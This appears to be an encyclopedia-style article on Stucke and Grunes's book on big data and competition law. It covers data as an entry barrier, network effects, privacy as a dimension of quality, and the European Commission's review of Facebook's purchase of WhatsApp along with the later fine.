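# Maurice Stucke and Allen Grunes's "Big Data and Competition Policy" (2016)

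## The book, its authors and the dispute it joined

*Big Data and Competition Policy* (2016), by Maurice Stucke and Allen Grunes, is a book about how competition law should treat firms that gather and use large amounts of data. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals to fix prices and dominant firms to shut out competitors by unfair means. It also lets the state stop mergers that would harm competition. Stucke and Grunes argue that control of data can give a firm lasting power over a market, and that the authorities often miss this because they look mainly at prices. Many of these firms, especially search engines and social networks, charge their users nothing.

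Both authors are former attorneys of the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice, which enforces American competition law alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They later founded the Konkurrenz Group, where Grunes, according to the American Antitrust Institute, advised small businesses, Fortune 500 companies, consumer groups and labour organisations. Grunes had spent more than a decade at the Division, and in January 2020 returned to an earlier employer, the law firm Brownstein (2020). Stucke is also a professor of law at the University of Tennessee and, according to ProMarket's profile, *Maurice E. Stucke*, was a senior policy adviser to the FTC in 2022 and 2023. The Institute for New Economic Thinking counts him among the New Brandeis school, a group of scholars who reject the approach to antitrust that has prevailed since the 1980s. He has nonetheless worked with officials,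 assisting with Thiemann and Gonzaga's *Big Data* (2016), a background paper from the competition division of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

### Some terms of competition law

Firms above a certain size must notify an authority before they merge (in the United States the Justice Department and the FTC, in Europe the European Commission for the largest deals). The authority's staff then try to predict whether the merger would reduce competition enough to harm customers. If the only two driving schools in a town merge, learners can no longer leave one for the other, and lessons will probably get more expensive or worse. If one of the schools buys a bakery, little changes for learners.

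In the first case, the staff fear market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or lower quality without losing enough customers to make the change unprofitable. A café beyond airport security has some market power because passengers have nowhere else to go, so it can charge more for worse sandwiches.

Market power lasts only if newcomers stay away, so arguments about it soon turn to entry barriers. Broadly defined, an entry barrier is anything that makes it slow or costly for a new firm to compete with established ones. For example, a firm that wanted to compete with an existing ferry line would need an expensive ship, so the cost of the ship is a barrier under this definition. The economist George Stigler preferred a narrower definition, which counts only costs that newcomers bear and established firms do not. The existing line had to buy a ship too, so Stigler would not count the ship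 as a barrier, but he would count a harbour fee that only newcomers pay.

The choice of definition matters much more when the example is a search engine's user records instead of a ship, because the established engine also had to collect its records from nothing. ICLE's *Competition in markets involving data* (2019), a submission to the FTC from the International Center for Law & Economics, relies on Stigler to argue that data are unlikely to be a barrier. *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange* (2020) recommends dropping the label "barrier" and fully analysing entry in the market at hand. That is sensible advice, but somebody still has to find out how long a newcomer would need to gather enough data.

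A multi-sided platform is a business that serves two or more linked groups. Commercial radio, an old example, serves listeners who pay nothing and advertisers who pay. Antitrust reviewers who look only at the paying side can miss half of the business. Stucke and Grunes (2015) recall in *Debunking the Myths over Big Data and Antitrust* that, after a 1996 statute set off a wave of mergers among American radio stations, the Justice Department's settlements dealt with advertising and ignored what listeners got.

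Network effects arise when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. Stucke and Grunes give the example of the telephone, which is not worth having if it reaches only six people. Network effects benefit subscribers of a large network but make it hard for anyone to start a small one.

Writers on data often confuse two properties of goods. A good is non-rivalrous if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. A football match on subscription television is both, because an extra viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the broadcaster can shut out any household that does not pay. So a non-rivalrous good is not necessarily open to outsiders. Data are plainly non-rivalrous, since two shops can both know a customer's address. The disagreement is over whether data are excludable. ICLE holds that it is difficult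 to stop others using the same data. Stucke and Grunes ask, in a heading of their fourth chapter, why firms then try to keep third parties out. Both may have a point, because it is hard to keep a single fact about a customer from rivals but easy to deny them access to a log of a billion searches.

Before judging market power, an authority has to know which products compete with one another. The usual method is the SSNIP test, named for a small but significant and non-transitory (lasting) increase in price. Suppose one firm sells all the still bottled water in a country and raises the price by 5 per cent for a year or more. If it sells 1,000 bottles a day at £1.00 and each costs 60p to supply, it earns £400 a day. At £1.05 it earns 45p a bottle and must sell 889 bottles to earn as much. If it loses more than 111 sales a day to sparkling water or tap water, the increase is unprofitable, and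 still water is too narrow a market to study alone. The analyst then adds the closest substitute, sparkling water, and repeats the test, adding products until the increase would be profitable. The products in the group at that point make up the market. This calculation does not work for a free service, because 5 per cent of zero is zero. Stucke and Grunes discuss this problem in their seventh chapter, along with a version of the test that uses quality instead of price.

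### The exchange of 2014 and 2015

By 2014, calls for antitrust action over data were growing. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy regulator, issued a preliminary opinion on the subject in March, and in November the European Parliament urged the Commission to enforce the competition rules decisively in online search. Some academics and campaigners wanted dominant firms to share their user data with rivals.

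Darren Tucker and Hill Wellford, partners at the law firm Morgan Lewis, replied in December 2014 in *Big Mistakes Regarding Big Data* that antitrust had little to add, because online markets are easy to enter and data are cheap and plentiful. They did not rule out that a firm might break the law through its use of data, but they asked courts and regulators to be cautious. They disclosed that they represented Google on certain matters related to the subject and had received no funding for the article.

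Stucke and Grunes answered twice. In *No Mistake About It*, published in April in the same periodical (The Antitrust Source), Grunes and Stucke (2015) urged the agencies to understand the trade-offs that big data brings and to find the right tools for them. *Debunking the Myths* followed in May. By then, two events had intensified the argument. The Wall Street Journal had obtained half the pages of a 2012 report in which FTC staff recommended a complaint against Google, which the commissioners decided not to bring. The European Commission had also formally charged Google with favouring its own shopping service in search results. Stucke and Grunes warned that the missing pages of the FTC report might contain important qualifications. They were less careful in describing their opponents. They cite Tucker and Wellford as an example of those who think big data is a passing fad, although Tucker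 and Wellford praise its benefits at length and doubt only that it is a problem for antitrust.

The May article is a reply to ten "myths", and the authors made the same ten, almost word for word, the subject of the book's first chapter. In plain words, the beliefs they reject are these:

1. Privacy law and competition law have different goals.
2. The tools that competition officials already have can deal with every issue that big data raises.
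3. Market forces are already solving privacy problems.
4. Online industries that run on data have no network effects.
5. Online markets that run on data have low entry barriers.
6. Data hardly matter to competition, because they are everywhere, cheap and easy to get.
7. Data hardly matter to competition, because dominant firms cannot keep key data from smaller ones or gain an advantage by using data.
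8. Officials can leave these industries alone, because new competition always turns up from somewhere unexpected.
9. Officials can leave these industries alone, because free goods and services generally benefit consumers.
10. People who use free services cannot reasonably expect privacy.

The sixth myth comes almost word for word from Tucker and Wellford, who call data "ubiquitous, low cost, and widely available". Several of the ten myths are sweeping statements, so Stucke and Grunes claim fairly little by rejecting them, and do not commit themselves to the opposite. They argue, for instance, that entry barriers are neither always low nor always high, that they vary by industry, and that low barriers can rise.

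### What the book covers

The publisher describes the book as the first detailed account of big data and its relation to competition law in the European Union and the United States, written for practitioners, policy makers and academics. Stucke and Grunes define big data by four properties: volume, velocity, variety and value. Volume is the amount of data, and velocity is the speed at which a firm can collect and analyse them. Speed can matter even when the data are public, because the firm that reads them first can act first. Variety is the range of types and sources of data. Value depends on the other three properties, and can grow when a firm combines data from different sources, such as a shopper's receipts and the same person's phone location records, and learns something that neither source showed alone.

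Stucke and Grunes share the first three properties with Tucker and Wellford, who use a "3V" definition from the research company Gartner and note that some people add veracity as a fourth. By adding value instead, Stucke and Grunes turn a description of a computing problem into one about what firms will pay or fight for. In the 2015 article, they apply this to merger review and argue that if value comes from volume, variety and speed, firms will buy other firms to get data. They cite an estimate that mergers related to big data rose from 55 in 2008 to 134 in 2013.

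The book has 22 chapters in five parts. After the chapter on the myths, Part I (chapters 2 to 5) covers what big data is, what it is worth to firms, and why markets have not given people the privacy they want. Part II is a single chapter on the "mixed record" of American and European authorities with mergers in which data mattered, including Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp. One of its headings notes the Justice Department's 2014 win in a case over the merger of Bazaarvoice and PowerReviews, two suppliers of customer-review software.

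In Part III (chapters 7 to 9) Stucke and Grunes give three reasons for that record: agencies concentrate on what they can measure, which is price; data-driven mergers often fall outside the customary categories; and officials tend to treat privacy as separate from competition. Part IV (chapters 10 to 16) covers the risks of ignoring data. Most of it concerns entry barriers and network effects, but the last chapter also covers the costs of weak antitrust enforcement in farming and finance. The analysis of network effects ends with a section headed "Domination is not Guaranteed".

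Part V (chapters 17 to 22) is titled as a research agenda, so readers should not expect finished rules. One chapter is about the "data-opoly", Stucke and Grunes's word for a firm that is dominant because it controls a platform and the data that flow through it. In other chapters they discuss how to test merging firms' promises that pooled data will benefit customers, and why agencies should re-examine mergers they have cleared to see whether their forecasts came true.

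### Reception

Reviewers liked the book. Mleczko (2018), in *Maurice E. Stucke, Allen P. Grunes, Big Data and Competition Policy*, a three-page review for a University of Warsaw journal of antitrust and regulation, judged it exceptionally valuable and its subject new to the literature. Mleczko, who worked at the Polish competition authority and a research institute, expected the proposals at the very least to inspire authorities that want to give privacy more weight. Mleczko was just the kind of reader the authors had in mind, but the review is nearly all summary, and Mleczko goes through the parts and the myths in order without testing any of them.

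The other notice is a passing mention in Powles's (2017) Times Higher Education review of *Virtual Competition*, which Stucke wrote with the Oxford competition lawyer Ariel Ezrachi. Powles describes *Big Data and Competition Policy* as a companion to that book, calls it "unimaginatively titled but brilliantly executed", and says *Virtual Competition* depends on it for some of its pivotal claims. Powles also credits both works with exposing competition in digital markets as a mirage, which is a stronger claim than any in the authors' guarded headings.

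Some articles on the wider debate have criticized Stucke and Grunes's work. *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, an attack on alarm about digital markets, cites *Debunking the Myths* as an example of scholarship that expects network effects from data to lead "inevitably" to concentrated markets. This is a misreading, because Stucke and Grunes wrote that some data-driven industries have network effects, and that these "at times" let big firms grow until they dominate.

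Yun, of George Mason University, raised an objection in 2019 that is harder to dismiss. He argued that big data seems not to be an antitrust concern in itself, because it alone had not yet given any agency in the United States or Europe grounds for a challenge. Stucke and Grunes had offered a partial answer in *Data-opolies* (2017), where they complained that American agencies had not meaningfully prosecuted monopolistic abuses of any kind for sixteen years. When agencies bring so few cases, the lack of one about data proves little. This answer is weaker for Europe, because Stucke and Grunes themselves contrast the European Commission's record with the American one.

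## Why the authors think data can entrench a firm

The defence that Stucke and Grunes set out to answer begins with the fact that using data does not use them up. Tucker and Wellford imagine an advertising network that works out that a phone's owner lives in Connecticut, likes to travel and has a dog. Nothing stops another network from learning the same things, and for a frequent internet user dozens of firms probably have. Firms can also buy data. Tucker and Wellford put the price at about $0.0005 a person for basic demographic details, and well under a dollar for a detailed profile of someone about to make a purchase. Data also soon lose their value unless a firm keeps collecting new ones. Tucker and Wellford cite an estimate that 70 per cent of unstructured data (text, images and anything else that does not come in neat tables) is out of date after 90 days.

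They add that a newcomer needs little data to start. Google overtook Yahoo within a few years of entering, although Yahoo had data on several hundred million users, and Facebook did the same to MySpace. Google and Facebook both collected their data after they had opened for business. They also argue that having less of something than an established firm, such as a smaller factory, is not in itself a barrier to entry.

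Kennedy (2017) answered Stucke and Grunes by name in *The Myth of Data Monopoly*, a paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. He argued that one kind of data can often replace another. Traffic planners, for example, once relied on road sensors and can now use mobile phone locations. He also argued that extra data may add less and less, as in opinion polling. A pollster has to interview four times as many people to halve the margin of error, so a firm with an enormous sample may know hardly more than a firm with a large one.

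### Whether rivals can get the data

Much of this defence is true, but data being non-rivalrous does not mean that a firm without them can get them. Stucke and Grunes point out that companies spend heavily on gathering and analysing data, and offer free services to collect data that nobody can get elsewhere. They expected dominant firms to go further, by signing exclusive deals with outside data suppliers and opposing rules that would let users take their data to a competitor. All this would waste money if data were as plentiful as the defence claims.

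Their example of such conduct is weaker than the general point. In the leaked 2012 report, FTC staff alleged that Google had used contracts to deny Microsoft the scale it needed in search. But three FTC commissioners responded to the leak by saying that all five commissioners had agreed there was no legal basis for action over search, the main subject of the investigation.

One of Tucker and Wellford's examples helps the case that data can entrench a firm. They mention DuckDuckGo, a small search engine that drew on more than 100 sources, to show that a newcomer can get what it lacks from others. Those sources included Yahoo, Yandex and Bing, so DuckDuckGo depended partly on bigger search engines being willing to supply it.

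Stucke and Grunes suggest asking any company that calls data insignificant whether it would license its consumer data to competitors, and at what price. A refusal would show that the data are worth something, which rebuts the claim that data have "little, if any" competitive significance. But it would not show how significant they are or that the company has market power, since even a bakery with no market power would refuse to give its recipes to a competitor. Kennedy adds that a company might also refuse because selling data to rivals would put it in a market where the authorities could accuse it of dominance.

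In a 2008 merger case, TomTom, a Dutch maker of satellite navigation devices, wanted to buy Tele Atlas, one of the two main suppliers of digital road maps. The deal was less of a threat to competition if new map suppliers could easily enter the market, and TomTom argued that they could. Google and Microsoft already had online maps, and TomTom said they could bring these up to the standard needed for navigation by using corrections from their users instead of driving every road. According to Stucke and Grunes, the European Commission replied that this would be costly and slow even for those two companies.

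The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.4854* (2008), its decision on the merger, explains why navigation databases are hard to replicate. A map that shows only where streets are can't guide a car, because the driver also needs to know about one-way streets and banned turns. Tele Atlas and its competitor NAVTEQ sent vehicles down each road to record such things, and the Commission found that this was still indispensable. A phone manufacturer estimated that replicating the two databases would take 1,000 people five to ten years, while a carmaker estimated that it would take 2,000 people six to eight years. Anyone may look at a road sign, so the data were neither rivalrous nor secret, and the barrier was the cost of collecting them. The Commission cleared the merger despite this barrier.

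The 2015 article leaves out what happened next. The Office of Fair Trading's *Completed acquisition by Motorola Mobility Holding (Google, Inc.) of Waze Mobile Limited* (2013), a decision by what was then Britain's competition authority, lists four established owners of large navigable maps. One was Google, which had entered by sending out its own vehicles, much as the Commission would have expected, and another was OpenStreetMap, which got its data from the public, much as TomTom had said someone could. So the barrier was real, but within about five years a very rich firm had spent enough to overcome it and a large group of contributors had found a way around it.

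### Four network effects

Stucke and Grunes think data differs from ships or factories, which are also costly to acquire, because a lead in data can reinforce itself. Stucke and Ezrachi had reviewed network effects in search engines in *When Competition Fails to Optimize Quality*. Chapters 11 to 13 of *Big Data and Competition Policy* cover four kinds of network effects.

Traditional network effects, like those of the telephone or Facebook, need no data at all (they were an issue when Facebook bought WhatsApp).

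With scale of data, users benefit from other users' past behaviour rather than from their presence on the service. Stucke and Grunes describe this in the heading of chapter 12 as trial and error, or "learning-by-doing". For example, a search engine lists links, records which one a user picks, and may move that link up for the next person.

The scope of data is its variety. Suppose someone types "jaguar" into a search engine, meaning either the car or the animal. A million other people's clicks show which meaning is more common, but not which one this person has in mind. An engine whose owner also runs a map service, and knows from it that the person spent the morning at car dealers, can make a good guess, while a rival with just as many searches but no map service cannot.

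Spill-over effects run from one side of a multi-sided platform to another. Advertisers want to be where the users are, and will pay more to reach users the platform has a lot of data about. A platform that leads in users who pay nothing can therefore gain market power over its business customers.

Waze, an Israeli navigation app, needed many drivers because they supplied its map and traffic reports. The Office of Fair Trading was told that mapping is a "positive feedback business", in which more users create more data, which improves the app and attracts more users. But Waze needed a minimum number of drivers in each country before it could tell which main roads were jammed at rush hour. Stucke and Grunes call this a chicken-and-egg dilemma, because the app has to be good to attract drivers but needs their data to become good.

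Google bought Waze in June 2013 for $966 million. Waze had grown quickly in Britain, from at most 100,000 registered users at its launch there in 2010 to somewhere between 500,000 and four million (the published decision gives only ranges). The Office of Fair Trading nonetheless found that Waze had not reached the scale at which network effects would speed up its growth. According to *OFT clears Google's takeover of Waze*, a news item by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the authority did not expect Waze to become a significant competitor in Britain. The authority thus took the weakness of Waze's feedback loop as a sign that the merger would do little harm, while Stucke and Grunes take it as a sign of how hard it is to challenge a firm whose loop is already running.

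An invented example shows when scale matters. Suppose a search engine needs 50 clicks on a query before it can rank the results well, and each search produces one click. One firm handles 90 per cent of all searches and another handles 10 per cent. They would need this long to collect the 50 clicks:

| Searches for the query each month | Firm with 90% | Firm with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17 days | 5 months |
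| 100,000 | 24 minutes | under 4 hours |

The difference hardly matters for the common query, as Kennedy's point about polling would suggest, but the small firm gives poor results for the uncommon one for five months. If clicks also lose their value after 90 days, the small firm never has more than about 30 useful clicks and so never reaches the 50 it needs, while the large firm has about 270. Tucker and Wellford think staleness helps newcomers, but in this example it protects the leader.

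The large firm could solve the small firm's problem by giving it a copy of the log. The large firm would still have all its click data, but it would lose its lead. The data in the example are non-rivalrous, and the small firm's only problem is that it cannot get them.

### Nowcasting

Stucke and Grunes argue that a dominant firm can use its data to spot competitors as they emerge. They call this "nowcasting", a word economists borrowed from short-term weather forecasting and use for tracking the economy in real time with large amounts of data. If searches for a new app suddenly climb, for example, the owner of the search engine can see this well before the press or the authorities do. It can then buy the start-up while it is still small, or push it down the search results so that fewer people find it. Stucke and Grunes compare this to a radar system that lets a monopolist shoot down planes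 soon after they take off from distant fields, and they write that Microsoft had nothing like it in the 1990s.

The authority also has little evidence that the purchase would harm competition, because the start-up has few customers and an uncertain future when the dominant firm buys it. Stucke and Grunes think an authority that followed the reasoning in the Waze case would dismiss most such threats as speculative.

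Kennedy replies that having information does not make managers wise. Microsoft, for example, wrote off $13 billion after buying the advertising company aQuantive and Nokia's phone business. The example shows that data-rich firms make bad purchases, but a firm can overpay for a competitor and still eliminate it. A better reason for caution is that the 2015 article describes what a dominant firm could do but names no firm that had done it. The Waze decision does not settle the matter, because the published version redacts most of the material about Waze from Google's internal documents. The book's heading on the subject also makes a limited claim, that "some" data-opolies are more dangerous than Microsoft was.

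### What the economic models add

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2017), in *Competing with Big Data*, turned the feedback loop into mathematics. In their model two firms compete for a fixed number of users, each of whom uses one firm. If firm 1's quality exceeds firm 2's by Δ, firm 1's market share is (1 + Δ)/2, so equal quality gives each firm half. The firms take turns to invest. Raising quality by an amount x costs a firm

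γx²/2 + αx(1 − D),

where D is its market share in the previous period, γ is the general difficulty of innovating, and α is the importance of user data. The second term is the penalty for having few users. If α is 0.5, a firm with 90 per cent of the market pays a penalty of 0.05 for each unit of improvement, and a firm with 10 per cent pays 0.45.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, for almost any starting difference in quality, such a market eventually tips: one firm gets nearly all the users and keeps them. The smaller firm stops investing because the leader can match any improvement more cheaply. The leader knows this and stops investing too, so users get little innovation from either. If the firms have to share their user data, both face the same costs and this cause of tipping disappears, although overall welfare could rise or fall.

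This model is the most rigorous support for Stucke and Grunes's reasoning, but it depends on the assumption that the penalty falls in a straight line as market share rises. Extra data therefore never become less useful, which rules out Kennedy's objection from the start. That assumption may be less unrealistic for search than it looks. Prüfer and Schottmüller cite Microsoft's chief economist, Preston McAfee, for the finding that more than half of all queries are unique in the year. No engine can collect 50 clicks on such queries, so each has to guess from similar ones, and a bigger log helps it do so.

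The model also sets the price to users at zero, so a firm that has fallen behind cannot pay people to come back. Hagiu and Wright's *Data-enabled learning* (2021) presents a model in which an established firm competes with an entrant that has less data, and either may charge very low or even negative prices. The firm that would create the most value for users over time wins, even if it started with less data, because an entrant with more to learn will accept bigger losses now to win customers it can learn from. But when switching is costly and users expect everyone else to stay with the established firm, they may all stay, even though the entrant would serve them better.

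The two models differ mainly on whether the weaker firm can catch up by running at a loss, which depends on who will fund the losses. Stucke and Grunes doubt that many investors would fund a new search engine, given Google's market share and the more than $4.5 billion that Microsoft had reportedly put into Bing. Hagiu and Wright's entrant needs investors who will wait a very long time for a return.

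Hagiu and Wright also argue that data feedback loops are usually weaker than traditional network effects. A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, but it cannot buy the friends who keep someone on a social network. A firm often learns little more after a fairly small number of customers, and it has to keep working to get anything from the data, while a social network becomes more useful whenever somebody joins. Some learning creates no network effect. For example, a smart thermostat learns the habits of one household, which makes that household less likely to switch but does not improve the product for other households.

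Hagiu and Wright's view bears directly on the word "data-opoly". Facebook and Amazon have both traditional network effects and a great deal of data, and Hagiu and Wright suspect that people credit the data with strength that comes from the network. They still think consumers can be harmed, because a firm that pulls ahead faces less pressure from rivals and can offer users a worse deal. But they warn that forcing firms to share data can backfire, because an entrant that expects free data has less reason to compete for customers.

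In *The Impulse to Condemn the Strange*, Krzepicki, Joshua Wright and Yun argue that big data involves nothing new, only economies of scale, learning by doing, and research and development, which antitrust lawyers already know. Stucke and Grunes could accept most of this, since they use "learning-by-doing" in a chapter heading themselves. A barrier can keep firms out even if it is familiar, and economies of scale are a standard reason small firms struggle to enter a market.

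### How far the claim goes

Manne and Auer, in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, place the fear that data can entrench a firm in a long line of gloomy forecasts that includes dystopian novels and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that predicted a collapse in population and industry within a century. Their economic argument is that a monopoly that relies on data is "built on sand", because data are only information, and information is hard to keep to oneself. A mobile operator such as Verizon has plenty of data that advertisers could use instead of Google's, and start-ups can "scrape" (automatically copy) what they need from public websites.

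The argument that one set of data can replace another works better for advertising than for search. An advertiser may be content with Verizon's location data, but a search engine can't learn from those data which link people choose after an unusual query. Manne and Auer concede that one set of data cannot always replace another, and that a database may be proprietary even when the facts in it are not. They answer that a firm with unique data has usually earned them through foresight or skill. That may be true, but Stucke and Grunes are asking how long the firm will keep its position, not whether it deserves it.

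The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest about how often data give a firm lasting power. Sokol and Comerford (2016), in *Antitrust and Regulating Big Data*, oppose intervention and report the economist Andres Lerner's view that feedback loops are much weaker in practice than people think. Yet they call data on queries and clicks "a highly valuable input" to good search results and accept, as Stucke and Grunes do, that entry barriers differ from market to market.

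Stucke and Grunes wrote in 2017 that data-driven markets "can be monopolized", and Stucke wrote in *Should We Be Concerned About Data-opolies?* (2018) that data-opolies "can also be more durable than some earlier monopolies". Kennedy attributes a stronger view to the pair, that merely possessing a lot of data can give a firm power that rivals can never challenge.

Kennedy also lists large firms that failed, among them MySpace, AltaVista and BlackBerry. He says Stucke and Grunes blame such failures on bad management and outdated technology, and he replies that dominance did not save these firms from either. But Stucke and Grunes never claimed that it would. They wrote in 2015, "In the long run, monopolists, like the rest of us, die," but they were concerned about the harm a dominant firm can do in the meantime.

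## Privacy as quality and the Facebook/WhatsApp merger

Stucke and Grunes argue that firms offering free services compete for users on quality, and that privacy is part of quality. A merger or monopoly that weakens privacy can therefore harm users even when the service is free. The owner of a free messaging app can't easily harm them by raising the price, as a dominant firm that charges for its product can, but it can show more adverts, leave faults unfixed or collect more of their personal data.

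Stucke and Grunes treat only some privacy complaints as competition cases. In one of their examples, a landlord who secretly records a tenant's bedroom breaks privacy law but not competition law. Privacy becomes a competition issue when firms try to win users by promising to protect their data. If Google bought DuckDuckGo, which offers more privacy, people who dislike Google's data collection would lose an alternative.

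Long before the book, American merger guidelines recognized that sellers with market power may lessen competition on quality, service or innovation as well as on price. Manne and Sperry, who quote the 1997 version in *The Problems and Perils of Bootstrapping Privacy and Data* (2015), oppose bringing privacy into antitrust but call this idea "largely unobjectionable in the abstract". They disagree with Stucke and Grunes mostly about whether anyone can apply it.

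### Measuring a fall in privacy

The SSNIP test is useless when a service is free and little better when the price is tiny. In 2014 WhatsApp charged users in Britain, Italy and some other countries $1 a year. Few people would change apps over a 5% increase of five cents, so the test would make WhatsApp look like a market of its own, even though most of its users also had other messaging apps.

The SSNDQ test replaces the price rise with a small but significant, lasting fall in quality. The test is workable for some kinds of quality, such as a search engine's response time, but a section of the book's seventh chapter covers the challenges of applying it to privacy.

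Suppose an app has 100 million users, and advertisers pay £2 a year for each. The app starts reading users' contact lists to target adverts better, and advertisers now pay £2.20. The app earned £200 million a year before the change and now needs about 91 million users to earn the same, so the change raises revenue unless more than about 9 million people leave. If 12 million leave, the app earns only £193.6 million, and the owner will go back to the old policy.

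Now suppose the owner buys a second app, and 6 million of the 12 million move to it, where advertisers pay £2 per user. The owner earns £205.6 million from the same 100 million people and keeps the new policy. The merger makes weakening privacy profitable, although neither app charges its users.

To do this calculation, an authority would need to know how many users would leave and what the extra data would be worth to advertisers. It would still not know whether reading contact lists reduces quality slightly, comparable to a 5 per cent price rise, or by a large amount. If users don't notice the change, they won't leave because of it, and the analyst may mistake their ignorance for a lack of alternatives.

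Esayas (2017), in *Competition in Dissimilarity*, suggests borrowing a rougher method from China's Supreme Court. In a dispute between the software companies Qihoo and Tencent, the court asked whether most users considered one free messaging service a close substitute for another. An authority can answer that from usage figures, but the answer does not show how users would respond if privacy got worse.

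### The objection that people don't mind

Most people who use free services hand over their data without much protest, which suggests that they don't greatly mind. This is an argument from revealed preference, in which economists infer what people value from what they choose. Manne and Sperry, whose organisation, ICLE, has received support from Google, Amazon and Facebook, point out that people almost always choose a free app with adverts over a 99-cent app without them.

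Stucke and Grunes reply that people's choices reveal their privacy preferences only if they know the benefits and drawbacks of what they are choosing, including the risks to their privacy, and the market offers options that match what they want. They think neither condition usually holds. They argue that someone who objects to a company scanning emails to target adverts should not have to go back to writing letters. They also cite a Pew survey in which 91 per cent of American adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use personal information.

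This is a good reply to the objection, but it also limits what Stucke and Grunes can claim. It implies that uninformed choices can't show whether people care a little or a lot about privacy. The survey doesn't settle that question either, because respondents can agree with a pollster without giving anything up.

Manne and Sperry's better argument is that collecting data can make a service worse in one way and better in another. A search engine that keeps more of its users' queries gives them less privacy and more relevant results. An authority would have to weigh the harm to people who care about privacy against the benefit to everyone else, and Manne and Sperry think few people care about privacy. They also doubt that a monopolist would gain anything by weakening privacy, since storing data for longer costs money. That is unconvincing when the firm sells targeted adverts, because the data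 help it earn more.

Stucke and Grunes acknowledge in a heading of chapter 17 that privacy is subjective, but authorities already deal with subjective qualities. *Digital Markets in EU Merger Control* (Ocello and Sjödin 2018), an article by two European Commission officials writing in a personal capacity, says the Commission counted "coolness" among the things on which messaging apps compete. The trade-off between privacy and usefulness is harder to deal with. Stucke and Grunes concede that agencies' existing tools can handle only egregious cases, in which there is compelling evidence that the firms compete on privacy and that the merger is meant to reduce that competition.

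### The Commission's decision on WhatsApp

Facebook agreed in February 2014 to buy WhatsApp for about $19 billion. WhatsApp had so little revenue that the deal fell below the European Commission's thresholds. Three member states could still have reviewed it, but Bird & Bird's *Automatic linking of Facebook and WhatsApp accounts* explains that Facebook chose a single review by the Commission. Facebook notified the deal on 29 August, and the Commission cleared it on 3 October without opening an in-depth investigation.

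WhatsApp had 600 million users worldwide and Facebook Messenger had about 300 million. The European Commission's *Commission approves acquisition of WhatsApp by Facebook* (2014) describes the three markets that officials examined: communication apps, social networking and online advertising.

The Commission decided that WhatsApp and Messenger were not close competitors in communication apps. People joined WhatsApp with a phone number and Messenger with a Facebook profile, and many used both on the same phone. They could also choose Line, Viber, Telegram and several others. The Commission had trouble measuring the firms' market positions. Ocello and Sjödin report that the Commission found fault with counts of downloads, messages and time spent, and settled on the share of surveyed users who had used each app within 30 days.

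The Commission accepted that network effects could keep competitors out, but thought these effects were weaker because the market was growing fast, companies' positions in it often changed, and launching an app took little time or money. Ocello and Sjödin add that 80 to 90 per cent of users in Europe used more than one app, so a person could try a new one without giving up the old one.

The Commission added, "for the sake of completeness", that the merger would not make the network effects much stronger anyway. Most WhatsApp users were already on Facebook, and Facebook had said it could not reliably match accounts across the two services.

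The Commission found that the two firms were at most distant competitors in social networking. WhatsApp sold no adverts, so the Commission considered whether Facebook might put adverts on WhatsApp after the merger or use WhatsApp data to target adverts on Facebook. It decided that neither would harm competition, because advertisers could advertise elsewhere and plenty of useful data would remain outside Facebook's exclusive control.

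The Commission's treatment of privacy was inconsistent. In its public statement, it said that privacy concerns arising from the concentration of data fell outside EU competition law. Yet in its decision, as Esayas shows, it listed privacy among the things communication apps compete on. It cited the firms' different privacy policies as one reason they were not close competitors. It also argued that the risk of losing users who cared about privacy would stop WhatsApp from introducing targeted adverts. After the merger was announced, many German users had downloaded the more private apps Threema and Telegram.

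### Strengths and weaknesses

According to a heading in the book's eleventh chapter, the Commission's analysis of network effects had both strengths and weaknesses. The Commission had reason to think that market positions changed quickly, since it had not listed WhatsApp as a competitor when it reviewed Microsoft's purchase of Skype in 2011.

The weaker part of the decision is its view that the two apps competed less with each other because their privacy policies differed. A café that bans smoking and one that allows it may compete for the same customers because of that difference. In a passage that Esayas cites, Stucke and Grunes say that WhatsApp offered more privacy to draw Facebook users away from Messenger. In Chapter 8 of the book, they question the more general belief that similar products compete more fiercely than dissimilar ones.

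Esayas goes further and argues that privacy was probably the main reason for WhatsApp's success. The evidence for this is weak, since WhatsApp was also easy to join, and Ocello and Sjödin report that most messaging apps did not compete mainly on privacy in 2014. Stucke and Grunes themselves observe that people choose a messaging app chiefly because their friends and relatives use it. This also weakens the Commission's reasoning, because Threema had only about 400,000 users and Telegram about 50 million, so a WhatsApp user who left for either would have lost touch with most contacts. Cole (2019) similarly argues that the Commission mistook a large number of apps for a competitive market.

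Graef, a researcher at KU Leuven, criticised the clearance soon after it was announced, before the full decision was public. She argued that the Commission had considered how WhatsApp's data could help advertisers but not how it could help Facebook's users. Even if the same people used both services, Facebook could learn new things about them from their messages, which could help it choose which stories to show them. Better stories would keep people on Facebook, where they would share more data. Graef conceded that this would not have changed the outcome, because Twitter, Google and Microsoft also held a lot of social data.

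The book also covers TomTom/Tele Atlas, Google/Waze and Google's purchases of the smart-home companies Nest and Dropcam. Its example of successful American enforcement is Bazaarvoice/PowerReviews, in which the Justice Department sued after the deal had closed and won at trial in January 2014. Retailers paid both companies for their review software, so the Department could show that the purchase threatened higher prices, without having to prove a loss of quality in a free service.

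### What happened to the data

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would link its users' data to their Facebook profiles, partly to target adverts, unless users opted out within 30 days. The Commission then found that this matching had already been technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. In May 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million. Facebook said its errors were unintentional, but the Commission considered them at least negligent.

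The fine did not overturn the merger's clearance. The European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017) explains that officials in 2014 had also assessed the merger on the assumption that user accounts could be matched, and had reached the same conclusion. Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, had sounded less sure a few months earlier. EPIC's *European Commission Begins Investigation of WhatsApp Privacy About-Face* (2016) quotes her as saying that keeping the data separate "wasn't the decisive factor" but was "still a part of the decision". The fine was less than 1 per cent of what Facebook had paid for WhatsApp. The European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed it in *Facebook/WhatsApp merger* (2017), but regretted that the Commission had not dealt with the concerns about consumers' data.

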